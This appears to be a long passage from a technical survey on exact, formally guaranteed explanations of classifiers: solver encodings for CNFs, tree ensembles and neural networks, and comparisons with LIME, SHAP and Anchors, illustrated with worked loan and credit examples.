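For breast cancer, one resulting formula classifies a tumor as benign unless it scores at least 6 for bare nuclei, at least 7 for clump thickness or at least 5 for uniformity of cell size. The formula has size 6, two less than the 2023 formula, and classified 97.1% of the test cases correctly. The test set was a tenth of the data, about 70 cases, so the formula made two errors.

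Across seven data sets, the formulas were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. But similar accuracy can mean that there was little to learn. In a data set on telephone marketing, the formula predicts that a customer will open a deposit account if they have done so before or if the call lasts at least 767 seconds. Its accuracy was between 88.1% and 90.3%, while always predicting "no" is right about 88% of the time. The bank knows how long a call lasts only after it ends, so the formula cannot help it decide whom to call.

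The search is slow, taking days on a powerful computing system in the worst case, whereas the tree methods ran much faster on an ordinary laptop. The search is feasible only because formulas begin to overfit while they are still short, so the solver never has to consider long ones.

The 2023 paper had already proposed a faster method. It selects a few promising features, then accepts each combination of their values for which at least half of the cases are positive. This takes polynomial time and gives the most accurate formula for those features. The formula can be shortened afterwards. The same group developed this idea in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization* (2024). However, the solver no longer searches over all features at once, so the result depends on how well the features are selected.

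### Explaining a classifier or replacing it

The formulas in these experiments predict what happened to borrowers, tumors and customers, not what an existing classifier outputs. They are alternatives to a neural network trained on the same data, and their error rates are weak evidence of how well they describe the network. If a formula is wrong about 27% of borrowers and a network about 24%, the two disagree on between 3% and 51% of borrowers. The disagreement is 3% if the formula repeats all the network's mistakes and 51% if they never make the same mistake.

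To explain a network, we must replace the target attribute with the network's own decisions. Jaakkola and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to run the classifier on every possible input and look for the formula that disagrees with it least often. Overfitting is then impossible, and the error falls to zero once the size limit reaches the size of the shortest equivalent formula. This is feasible for 15 features, which allow 32,768 inputs, but not for the 68 in the credit data. The other way is to run the classifier on a sample of realistic inputs. The formula can then be shorter because it need not fit improbable applicants, but it can overfit, so we need held-out cases again.

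If such a formula disagrees with the classifier on 5% of applicants, it does not indicate who those applicants are, and they may all belong to one group. Suppose a bank rejects everyone from a district that is home to 1% of its applicants, and otherwise follows a simple rule. The simple rule alone describes the bank's decisions with an error of at most 1%, but it omits the rejection of the whole district, which a regulator would be looking for.

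We can check whether the formula and the classifier agree on a single applicant by running both. Even if they agree, the formula may not correctly explain the decision. In the running example, p agrees with φ on the accepted applicant (1,1,0), but p does not explain the acceptance, because a steady income alone does not guarantee acceptance.

If the bank instead discards the network and uses the short formula to make its decisions, the formula describes the new classifier exactly. Its errors are then wrong predictions about borrowers and don't make the explanation false. Individual decisions also become easy to explain. The credit formula has three features and therefore eight possible inputs, so we can find every shortest explanation by hand. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost, which was a few percentage points for the credit data and about ten for the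 radar data.

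## Computing exact explanations in practice

A bank that keeps its existing classifier needs software to explain individual decisions. Finding a shortest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, so an exact tool has to search through sets of feature values and check whether a set guarantees the decision. The size of the classifier it can handle depends mainly on how much computation that check takes.

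### An encoding in answer set programming

Answer set programming states a search problem as a list of rules. The solver looks for an answer set, a set of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts supported by a rule. Some rules let the solver choose whether to include a fact, and others forbid certain combinations. Such rules can express any problem in NP. Rules whose conclusion is a disjunction, such as "a or b", extend the language to problems in Σ₂ᵖ. The solver then has to find a set of facts and also show that no smaller set would work, and this second task is a coNP problem.

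Jaakkola and colleagues used this language to search for shortest explanations when the classifier is a CNF. Their program receives the clauses and the literals of the input, and it has three parts:

1. For each literal of the input, choose whether to keep it.
2. Make the number of kept literals as small as possible.
3. Require that the kept literals guarantee the decision.

For an acceptance, ordinary rules are enough for part 3, because each clause only has to contain a kept literal or be true anyway. For a rejection, a second program, used as an oracle, takes the kept literals and searches for values of the other features that satisfy every clause. The kept literals explain the rejection exactly when the oracle finds no such values. A translation tool then merges the two programs into one with disjunctive rules.

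In the running example, the clauses are p and q ∨ ¬r, and the rejected input (1,0,1) has the literals p, ¬q and r. If the program keeps only r, the oracle finds p = 1 and q = 1, which satisfy both clauses, so r is not enough. If it keeps ¬q and r, the second clause is false whatever p is, so the oracle finds no satisfying assignment and these two literals are enough.

Part 2 counts literals but ignores negations, so for the accepted input (1,1,0) the solver may return p ∧ ¬r instead of the shorter p ∧ q. Jaakkola and colleagues leave the conversion to a shortest formula to a later step. To guarantee the shortest formula, that step would have to compare all the smallest sets of literals. Without this comparison, the formula's size exceeds the minimum by at most one.

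### Dominating sets and queens

Jaakkola and colleagues tested the program on two puzzles. In the first, the classifier accepts a set of vertices in a given graph if it is a dominating set, meaning that every vertex outside the set is adjacent to one in it. The graphs were random planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. In the second, the classifier accepts an arrangement of n queens on an n × n board if no two attack each other. This classifier has one feature per square, so 64 features for n = 8 and 576 for n = 24.

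The rejected inputs were either a smallest dominating set with one vertex removed or a solution to the queens puzzle with one queen moved to a wrong row. For dominating sets, the accepted input contained every vertex.

| Decision to explain | Sizes tested | Explanations found |
|---|---|---|
| Dominating set accepted | 100 to 550 vertices | a smallest dominating set |
| Dominating set rejected | 10 to 50 vertices | a vertex and its neighbors, none of them in the set |
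| Queens rejected | n = 8 to 24 | a misplaced queen, or two queens that attack each other |

Jaakkola and colleagues averaged the solver's running time over ten instances of each size, on machines with 16 GB of memory. The times grew roughly exponentially in all three experiments. Explaining rejections was harder than explaining acceptances, as expected from the complexity results for CNFs. They also found that finding the smallest explanation can take less time than deciding whether one of a given size exists, so users do not have to guess a bound.

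For dominating sets, rejections are slow to explain more because the method is general than because the instances are hard. The clauses contain no negations, so if we set every feature outside an explanation to true, the classifier can still reject only if the explanation makes some whole clause false. The shortest explanation is therefore the shortest clause that the input fails, which a program can find in one pass. With the four villages along a road and a single station at A, that clause is c ∨ d, because neither D nor its only neighbor, C, has a station.

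The queens results also need a closer look. Two queens that attack each other guarantee a rejection, but a single queen does so only if no solution has a queen on its square. This never happens on the 8 × 8 board, because every square has a queen in at least four of the 92 solutions, and the paper gives no example from a larger board.

The journal version by Jaakkola and colleagues adds an example with a black-box classifier, one whose inner workings are hidden. The program described above needs a CNF, so we must first express the classifier as one. If there are few features, we can run the classifier on every input and write one clause for each input it rejects. For instance, if it rejects (1,0,1), we write the clause ¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r, which is false only for that input.

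### Satisfiability solvers and tree ensembles

Random forests and boosted trees need no such listing, because a program can translate the trees directly into clauses. Marques-Silva describes the usual way to set up the search. The hard clauses, which the solver must satisfy, describe the model and require a different decision. Each soft clause, which the solver may violate, fixes one feature at its current value. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft ones as possible, so the features whose soft clauses it violates form a minimum contrastive reason. For the accepted input (1,1,0) of the running example, this reason contains only p.

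Izza and colleagues (2026) study exact explanations for both kinds of ensemble in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*. In boosted trees, each tree adds a number to the score of a class, and the class with the highest total wins. To check a sufficient reason, a solver can fix its feature values and search for the input that gives a rival class the largest lead over the winning class. If the rival still scores lower on that input, the fixed values guarantee the decision. Because the trees share features, the solver has to search for one input across all the trees together, not a separate worst case for each tree.

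For a minimum sufficient reason, two solvers can take turns. One proposes a smallest set of features that is consistent with the counterexamples so far, and the other looks for a new counterexample. For (1,1,0), the search could run as follows:

1. The first solver proposes the empty set. The second finds the rejected input (0,1,0), which differs only in p, so every sufficient reason must contain p.
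2. The first solver proposes {p}. The second finds (1,0,1), which differs in q and r, so a sufficient reason must also contain q or r.
3. The first solver proposes {p,q}. The second finds no counterexample, so {p,q} is a minimum sufficient reason.

In the worst case this takes exponentially many rounds, but a few counterexamples often rule out most sets. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a similar method to look for explanations that give ranges of values and apply to as many inputs as possible. For a borrower aged 43, such an explanation might contain the condition "aged between 30 and 60" where an ordinary sufficient reason contains "aged 43".

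All these explanations hold for every input, however far it is from the applicant's. According to Marques-Silva, careful encodings and fast MaxSAT solvers have made computing them possible for fairly complex ensembles. But ensembles with many deep trees are still difficult. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, therefore study ensembles of if-then rules, which have a simpler structure. They combine a satisfiability solver with constraints on the weighted sums that determine the winning class. On tabular and image data, this had a significant advantage over the MaxSAT method for tree ensembles. The two methods differ in both model and solver, so the result is useful to a bank that can still choose its model, but not to one that already has a forest.

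### Why large neural networks are out of reach

Researchers have made far less progress on neural networks. Marques-Silva sees no improvement in computing sufficient reasons for the networks' decisions since Ignatiev and colleagues presented the first experiments in 2019.

The difficult step is checking that the features in a candidate reason rule out a different decision. Many networks consist of units that output a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier may have to consider both cases for each unit, and 1,000 units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Verifiers avoid most combinations when the inputs vary so little that most units can only be in one case. But a sufficient reason for an image leaves all the other pixels free to take any value, so many units can be in either case. The deletion procedure needs one check per pixel, which is 784 checks for even a small image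 of 28 × 28 pixels. Finding a minimum reason can require exponentially many checks.

Researchers have therefore weakened the guarantee. A distance-restricted explanation is a set of features such that the decision stays the same if we keep their values and change each of the others by at most ε. For example, if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the decision stays the same when each pixel outside the explanation becomes lighter or darker by at most 0.05, but it may change if any of them shifts by more.

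Restricting the distance also changes what the explanation is about. If no change of at most ε to the whole image can alter the decision, the empty set is a distance-restricted explanation, even though the decision depends on the image. A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee but usually requires a longer explanation. For yes-or-no features, any ε below 1 is useless, because no other input is that close.

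### Freeing many pixels at once

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) speeds up the search by freeing many pixels in one step. Pixels that are harmless to free individually may change the decision when freed together, so FAME computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's. The bound assigns each pixel a contribution for each rival class and sets a limit on the total contribution for that class. A set of pixels is safe to free if its total stays within the limit for every rival class.

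Suppose the budgets for two rival classes are 10 and 20, and freeing each of three pixels would use (2,8), (7,4) and (3,3) of them, respectively. FAME first frees the third pixel, which uses at most 30% of any budget, and then the first. Together they use 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel as well would bring the first total to 12, over its budget of 10, so that pixel stays in the explanation. FAME then recomputes the bounds while allowing only a limited number of further pixels to vary. The new bounds are tighter and often let FAME free more pixels.

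The bounds never underestimate the danger that the decision changes, so the explanation is always sufficient within distance ε. They can overestimate it, so the explanation may still contain pixels that a more exact verifier could free. The table compares FAME with VERIX+, an existing tool that uses an exact verifier and returns subset-minimal explanations. In the last column, VERIX+ removes what it can from FAME's explanation. Each entry gives the average number of features and the time in seconds.

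| Network | VERIX+ | FAME | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its explanations can be shorter than subset-minimal ones because two subset-minimal sets can differ greatly in size. These networks are tiny, though. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each.

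Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a larger network with five convolutional layers, which classifies 32 × 32-pixel color photographs. They allowed each color value to change by at most 2 of its 255 steps. VERIX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated tightening took about 32 minutes per image on a data-center GPU and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, while a single round freed only about five. The researchers report a lower average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure and do not explain the difference. With either figure, the average explanation contains more than half of the image, and the guarantee covers only changes that a viewer would hardly notice.

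### Networks that are easier to explain

Another option is to choose a network whose structure makes explanation easier. A neural additive model has a small separate network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

It accepts if the sum is at least 0. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds minimum distance-restricted explanations for such models. To explain an acceptance, a verifier first estimates how far each feature could lower the sum by changing within ε. The estimates only have to be precise enough to rank the features. The algorithm then fixes the features with the largest possible drops, using binary search to find how many it must fix.

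For example, suppose that the sum is 3 and that four features could lower it by 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. If we fix the first, the others can lower the sum by at most 2.7, so one feature is enough. If the deletion procedure considers the features in the order given, it frees the first, has to keep the second and third, and frees the fourth, so it ends with two features instead of one.

Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with the deletion procedure on three data sets, once with the features in a fixed order and once with the features ordered by how sensitive the output is to each one.

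| Data set | Minimum explanation | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new algorithm was much faster on the first two data sets but slower on the third. Its explanations were on average at least as short on every data set, as they have to be, and on the breast cancer data they used about a quarter as many features.

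The verifier accounts for most of the time. When Bassan and colleagues replaced it with 1,000 evenly spaced samples per check, explanations took 5 to 7 seconds. But the verifier could then confirm only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC, because the samples had missed narrow dips in the curves.

The restriction to additive models matters because they cannot represent a decision that depends on how two features combine, such as accepting when exactly one of two features is true. Bassan and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier still limits the size of the model.

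### Formulas for regions of inputs

All these methods for networks return a set of features to hold fixed. When features are numbers, such an explanation is narrow because it covers only inputs with exactly the same values for those features. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses interpolation to produce formulas that describe whole regions of the input space.

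When a solver proves that two formulas contradict each other, an interpolation algorithm can extract a third formula from the proof. This third formula follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only the symbols they share. In the method, the first formula describes the input, and the second describes the network together with a different decision. They share only the features, so the third formula is a condition on the features. It is true of the input and guarantees the decision, so it meets the two conditions of the special explanation problem.

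Consider a single unit that accepts when 2x + y − z ≥ 2, where x, y and z can be any numbers from 0 to 1. It accepts the input (1,1,0). One sufficient reason is x = 1 and y = 1, and another is x = 1 and z = 0. The interpolant

x = 1 and y ≥ z

also guarantees acceptance, since 2 + y − z is then at least 2. It covers every input that either sufficient reason covers and many more. No set of fixed values can express the comparison between y and z.

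The interpolant depends on the solver's proof and is not guaranteed to be the shortest or the easiest to read. With yes-or-no features, y ≥ z becomes q ∨ ¬r, and the interpolant above is then the running example φ, which is twice as long as the shortest explanation, p ∧ q. For numerical features, the shortest formula may not be the most useful, because a longer one can cover far more inputs.

### When the explainer is wrong

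A theorem about an algorithm does not rule out bugs in the program that implements it. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available exact explainer. Marques-Silva cites their work and argues that formal guarantees matter only if someone can validate the software.

A small mistake in the translation can produce a false explanation. The running example accepts when 2p + q − r ≥ 2. If a programmer writes > instead of ≥, the resulting formula accepts only (1,1,0). The solver can then return the lack of a guarantor as the explanation for rejecting (1,0,1), because the faulty formula rejects every applicant without one. The solver's proof is correct for that formula, but the explanation is false for the bank's real classifier, which accepts (1,0,0), an applicant who also has no guarantor.

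Some solvers write out their proofs so that a small separate program can check them. This catches errors in the solver but not in the translation. We can catch translation errors by running the real classifier on inputs that match the explanation. The example has only four applicants without a guarantor, and one of them exposes the bug. With many features, such tests can refute an explanation but not prove it.

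Another option is to prove that the explainer itself is correct, as Hurault and Marques-Silva did in 2023 for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. For neural networks, rounding is a further source of error. Bassan and colleagues note that even verifiers meant to be exact often use numerical tolerances, so the verifier and the network can give different results for an input very close to the decision boundary.

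## How exact explanations compare with LIME, SHAP and Anchors

LIME, SHAP and Anchors, the best-known tools for explaining classifiers, run the classifier on many variations of an input and summarize the outputs, without translating the classifier into a formula. This works for any classifier, including the large neural networks that exact methods cannot handle. But the summary can be false for inputs that the tool never tried. An explanation can also differ from an exact one without being wrong, because the tool may not be designed to find which features suffice for the decision.

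### LIME: a linear model near the input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has four steps:

1. Make many variations of the input by changing randomly chosen features. For a text, this means deleting words.
2. Run the classifier on each variation.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
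4. Fit a linear model with at most K features to the weighted outputs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In its general form, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how badly g matches the classifier f near the input, π defines "near", and Ω measures how complex g is. The special explanation problem also involves balancing accuracy against simplicity, but it allows no errors among the inputs that satisfy the explanation.

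In the running example φ = p ∧ (q ∨ ¬r), the applicant (1,1,0) has a steady income, a guarantor and no missed payment, and is accepted. Suppose LIME tries all eight inputs equally often and halves an input's weight for each feature that differs from the applicant's. The best linear model then gives the income a coefficient of 8/9, and the guarantor and the clean record 2/9 each. If we shrink the neighborhood, the coefficients approach 1, 0 and 0, because losing only the guarantor or only the clean record doesn't change the decision. These coefficients correctly describe φ close to the applicant, but they don't imply that a steady income is enough for acceptance, since φ rejects (1,0,1).

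### SHAP: sharing out the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. The players join a team one at a time, and each receives the increase in the team's value at the moment of joining, averaged over all possible orders. In SHAP the players are the features. The value v(S) of a set S is the classifier's expected output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are random. With n features, the score of feature i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

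|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

For the applicant (1,1,0), with each unknown feature true half the time, the values are:

| Known features | none | p | q | ¬r | p, q | p, ¬r | q, ¬r | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The income adds 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, so its score is (2 · 3/8 + 4 · 1/2) / 6 = 11/24. The guarantor and the clean record score 1/12 each. The three scores add up to 5/8, the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 3/8. SHAP thus measures how much each feature moved the output away from the average.

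Lundberg and Lee proved that, once we fix the value of every set of known features, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up correctly, missing features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when we change the classifier so that the feature contributes at least as much in every situation. They also showed that a linear regression like LIME's produces the same scores with different weights. With ten features, these weights give a set of one or nine known features 70 times the weight of a set of five. LIME gives the most weight to variations that keep nearly all the features. Calculating the scores exactly for n features needs the values of up to 2ⁿ sets, so SHAP tools usually estimate the scores from samples, often assuming that the features are independent.

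### Anchors: a rule that usually holds

In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had earlier built LIME, proposed explaining a decision by a rule. A rule's precision is the share of sampled inputs satisfying it for which the classifier makes the same decision as for the original input. The rule is an anchor if the original input satisfies it and its precision is at least τ, which they set to 0.95. An anchor is therefore a δ-sufficient reason with δ = τ, where the sampling method determines the probabilities.

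The Anchors search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It draws more samples when two candidates are hard to tell apart. Of the rules whose estimated precision meets the threshold, it returns the one that applies to the most inputs. Since precision is only estimated, there is a small chance that the rule's true precision is below the threshold.

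Whether a condition is an anchor depends on which inputs are common. Suppose that 20% of people with a steady income have a guarantor and, independently, 5% have missed a payment. Among people with a steady income, φ then accepts 1 − 0.8 · 0.05 = 96%, so "has a steady income" is an anchor for the applicant (1,1,0). The exceptions are systematic, though, because the bank rejects exactly those with a missed payment and no guarantor.

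A rule does have an advantage over a list of coefficients, because people can see when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's decisions on new cases and let them answer "I don't know". After seeing one explanation each, students with anchors answered 43% of the questions on census income data and got all of those right. Students with LIME explanations answered 89% and got 68% of those right.

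### Testing the heuristics

The Anchors paper informally describes an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that, if this is true, an anchor must pass the test for a sufficient reason, a check that takes one call to a solver.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran this test on boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. They explained every distinct case in five data sets with both LIME and Anchors. In the table below, an explanation fails if any possible combination of feature values is a counterexample to it. The last three columns give the average number of features in an anchor, in a subset-minimal sufficient reason and in a minimum one.

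| Data set | Cases | LIME fails | Anchors fails | Anchor | Subset-minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Anchors did well only on the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the decision. On the other datasets, its rules were too short. Anchors rarely gave correct explanations with superfluous features, but these made up as much as a fifth of LIME's explanations.

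The result for LIME means less than the result for Anchors, because LIME's top features are not meant to be sufficient for the prediction. LIME also needs a target length, so Ignatiev and colleagues gave it the length of an exact explanation and then treated the features it selected as a sufficient reason.

In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a small model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. The toad in the same data set is a counterexample, because it also lacks all four but the model classifies it as an amphibian. They repaired the anchor to get an exact explanation with six parts: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Their program runs the usual deletion procedure but tries to delete the features outside the anchor first, to keep as much of the original rule as possible. Here it kept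 "no milk" and "no fins".

A test that counts any counterexample as a failure treats a rule with one exception the same as a rule that is wrong half the time. *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) measured the share of exceptions. The study used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because they translate well into CNF. The researchers computed an anchor for each of 300 randomly chosen inputs from each of three data sets. They then used a program that approximately counts satisfying assignments to estimate how many of the inputs satisfying each anchor get the same decision.

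Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99, but the precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 on the lending data, 0.25 on the recidivism data and 0.34 on the census data. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

These figures look incompatible with the results in the Anchors paper, where the rules were nearly always right on real held-out cases. The table shows all three measurements for the data sets common to all three.

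| Data set | Anchors with a counterexample (Ignatiev and colleagues) | Gap between reported and counted precision (Narodytska and colleagues) | Precision on real test cases (Ribeiro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 80.5% | 0.34 | 96.2% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.13 | 99.3% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.25 | 94.8% |

The columns probably disagree mainly because they measure different things. The first is based on whether any exception exists, the second gives equal weight to every possible combination of feature values, and the third covers only people in the data. A rule with a counterexample can therefore still hold for 75% of all combinations and 95% of real people. The last column also comes from different classifiers, ensembles of 400 boosted trees, but this probably matters less. Anchors is designed to guarantee only something like the third figure, and its results on that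 measure are good. The low counts are mainly a reason not to use its rules on unusual inputs.

The researchers who ran the 2019 tests also develop exact explainers. Anyone can check the counterexamples by running the classifier, so this doesn't weaken them. But it may have influenced the decision to judge explanations by whether they hold for all combinations of feature values, which exact explanations do by definition.

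*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) gave Anchors uniformly sampled data, matching the distribution used to test its rules. The rules were still less precise than probabilistic sufficient reasons computed from the tree, and they often included features that the tree never tests on the input's path. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors for text, found a similar fault without using an exact explainer. Four anchors included the word "indie", although the model does not depend on it. The paper proves that an exhaustive search would never include such a word, so shortcuts in the standard software probably caused the error.

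### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP makes no claim about sufficiency, so counterexamples of this kind do not refute it. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva attacked it with a different argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scores for features should reflect how much each feature matters to the decision.
2. A feature that occurs in no subset-minimal sufficient reason is irrelevant to the decision.
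3. For some classifiers and inputs, SHAP gives an irrelevant feature a larger score, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one.
4. SHAP scores can therefore mislead people about which features matter.

An example with four yes-or-no features is enough to confirm the third premise. Suppose a bank approves every small loan, and approves a large loan only if the applicant has a steady income, a guarantor and a clean payment record. An applicant who meets all three conditions asks for a large loan and gets it. The only subset-minimal sufficient reason for the approval is the set of all three conditions. The size of the loan is irrelevant, because the bank would have approved a small loan too.

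To compute the SHAP scores, we assume that each feature is true half the time. The three conditions are interchangeable, so the effect of learning that the loan is large depends only on how many of them we already know are met.

| Conditions already known | Expected output before | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 | 1/8 | −7/16 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
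| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is equally likely when the features are put in a random order, so the loan size's score is the average of the changes, −17/64. All four scores must add up to 1 − 9/16 = 28/64, which leaves 45/64 for the three conditions, or 15/64 each. The loan size therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

A defender of SHAP can accept this calculation but reject the second premise. The negative score correctly reflects that large loans are harder to get and that this applicant succeeded despite asking for one. Whether a feature raised or lowered the expected output is a different question from whether the decision depended on it. The argument does succeed against a common way of reading SHAP scores, which is to rank features by the size of their scores. Someone who did this would put the loan size first and might advise the applicant to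 ask for less money, which would not change the decision.

The other reply keeps the Shapley value and changes the game. Marques-Silva himself now attributes the fault to the value that SHAP assigns to each set of features, not to how the Shapley formula divides it up. In 2025, Létoffé and colleagues proposed giving a set value 1 if it is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Researchers have used similar games to measure voters' power since the 1950s, giving a coalition value 1 if it can pass a motion. In the loan example, each of the three conditions now scores 1/3 and the loan size scores 0. For the applicant (1,1,0) of the running example, the income scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. These scores match the members' voting power in a committee of three where one member has a veto and needs the support of at least one colleague to pass a motion.

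Under this definition, a feature scores above zero if it is relevant and zero otherwise. A relevant feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one when it completes a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and an irrelevant feature never does this. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem does not rule out this definition, because it concerns how to divide the credit once the value of each set of features is given.

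The new game also has drawbacks. A set of features that secures the decision in 99% of cases gets the same value as the empty set. The score also doesn't show that the large loan counted against the applicant. Computing the value of even one set requires checking whether it guarantees the decision, which is a coNP problem in general. According to Marques-Silva, the practical alternatives to SHAP that use this game therefore check sufficiency only on a sample of inputs.

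### The case for the heuristics

For many classifiers, only heuristic explanations are practical. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain an image classification by Google's Inception network. Exact methods still have difficulty with much smaller neural networks.

The heuristics also need only the ability to run the classifier. A bank that buys credit scores from another company cannot translate that company's model into clauses without seeing its details, which the company may have good reasons to keep secret.

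Some uses of explanations don't require a guarantee. One classifier in the LIME paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation only had to raise a suspicion that the researchers could check in the data. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism.

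Exact explanations can also be too long. On the German credit data, even the minimum sufficient reasons in the 2019 test used an average of 6.3 of the 21 features, while the anchors used 2.2. Bassan and colleagues, who work on exact methods, say that such reasons are often criticized as too long and too rigid. However, part of the length comes from the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor with nine conditions for a person whom the classifier puts just above the threshold, at 57%, and suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

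The most serious objection to exact explanations is that they have to account for inputs that never occur. Census data, for example, records whether a person is a husband separately from the person's sex, so an exact explanation also has to hold for female husbands. A formula defining the possible inputs would exclude them, but listing every impossible combination is hard. A data set of real people leaves most of them out automatically.

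But the heuristics also use some impossible inputs. To test a rule on a table, Anchors keeps the values in the rule and copies the rest of the row from another person. It therefore also tests a rule that mentions "husband" but not "male" on rows that combine "husband" with "female". For images, Anchors replaces everything outside the rule with another picture, and Ribeiro and colleagues admit that the results are bizarre. SHAP creates similar mixtures whenever it treats dependent features as independent.

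An anchor that holds for 96% of applicants still fails for the other 4%, who may all belong to one group. A method that searches for exceptions is more likely to reveal such a group than one that averages over exceptions.

### Exact reasoning over samples

A compromise is to keep the exact definition but apply it only to a list of known inputs. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, developed fast algorithms for this, building on the sample-based explanations of Cooper and Amgoud. The list can contain training data or inputs already run through the classifier, so the method needs no access to the model's internals.

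Sufficient reasons over a sample can be found by comparing the applicant with every case in the sample that got a different decision. The set of features in which such a case differs from the applicant is a contrastive reason. A sufficient reason over the sample is any set that contains at least one feature from each of these contrastive reasons. Suppose the applicant (1,1,0) was accepted and the sample contains two rejected cases, (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The first case differs from the applicant only in the first feature, p, and the second differs in all three features, so {p} is a sufficient reason over this sample.

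Checking the guarantee now takes one pass through the table. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason takes time proportional to the table's size, but deciding whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features is NP-complete, one level below the general problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the algorithms on 30 data sets with up to 250 features and, in the largest, more than a million rows. They explained the labels recorded in the data and did not run a classifier. Computing all subset-minimal contrastive reasons took more than 250 seconds for seven of the data sets and almost nine hours for the slowest. Finding a minimum sufficient reason then took at most 67 seconds.

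*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) allows explanations to make errors but limits their length. The method runs the classifier on random inputs, and a solver then finds the rule with at most k of the applicant's features that makes the fewest mistakes on this sample. The paper compares the method with Anchors on neural networks trained on 25 data sets, using up to five features per rule. The solver's rules had a lower error on every data set. On COMPAS, the average error was 9% for the solver and 59% for Anchors. Anchors took less than a second per explanation, while the solver used its full one-minute time limit on more than half of the data sets.

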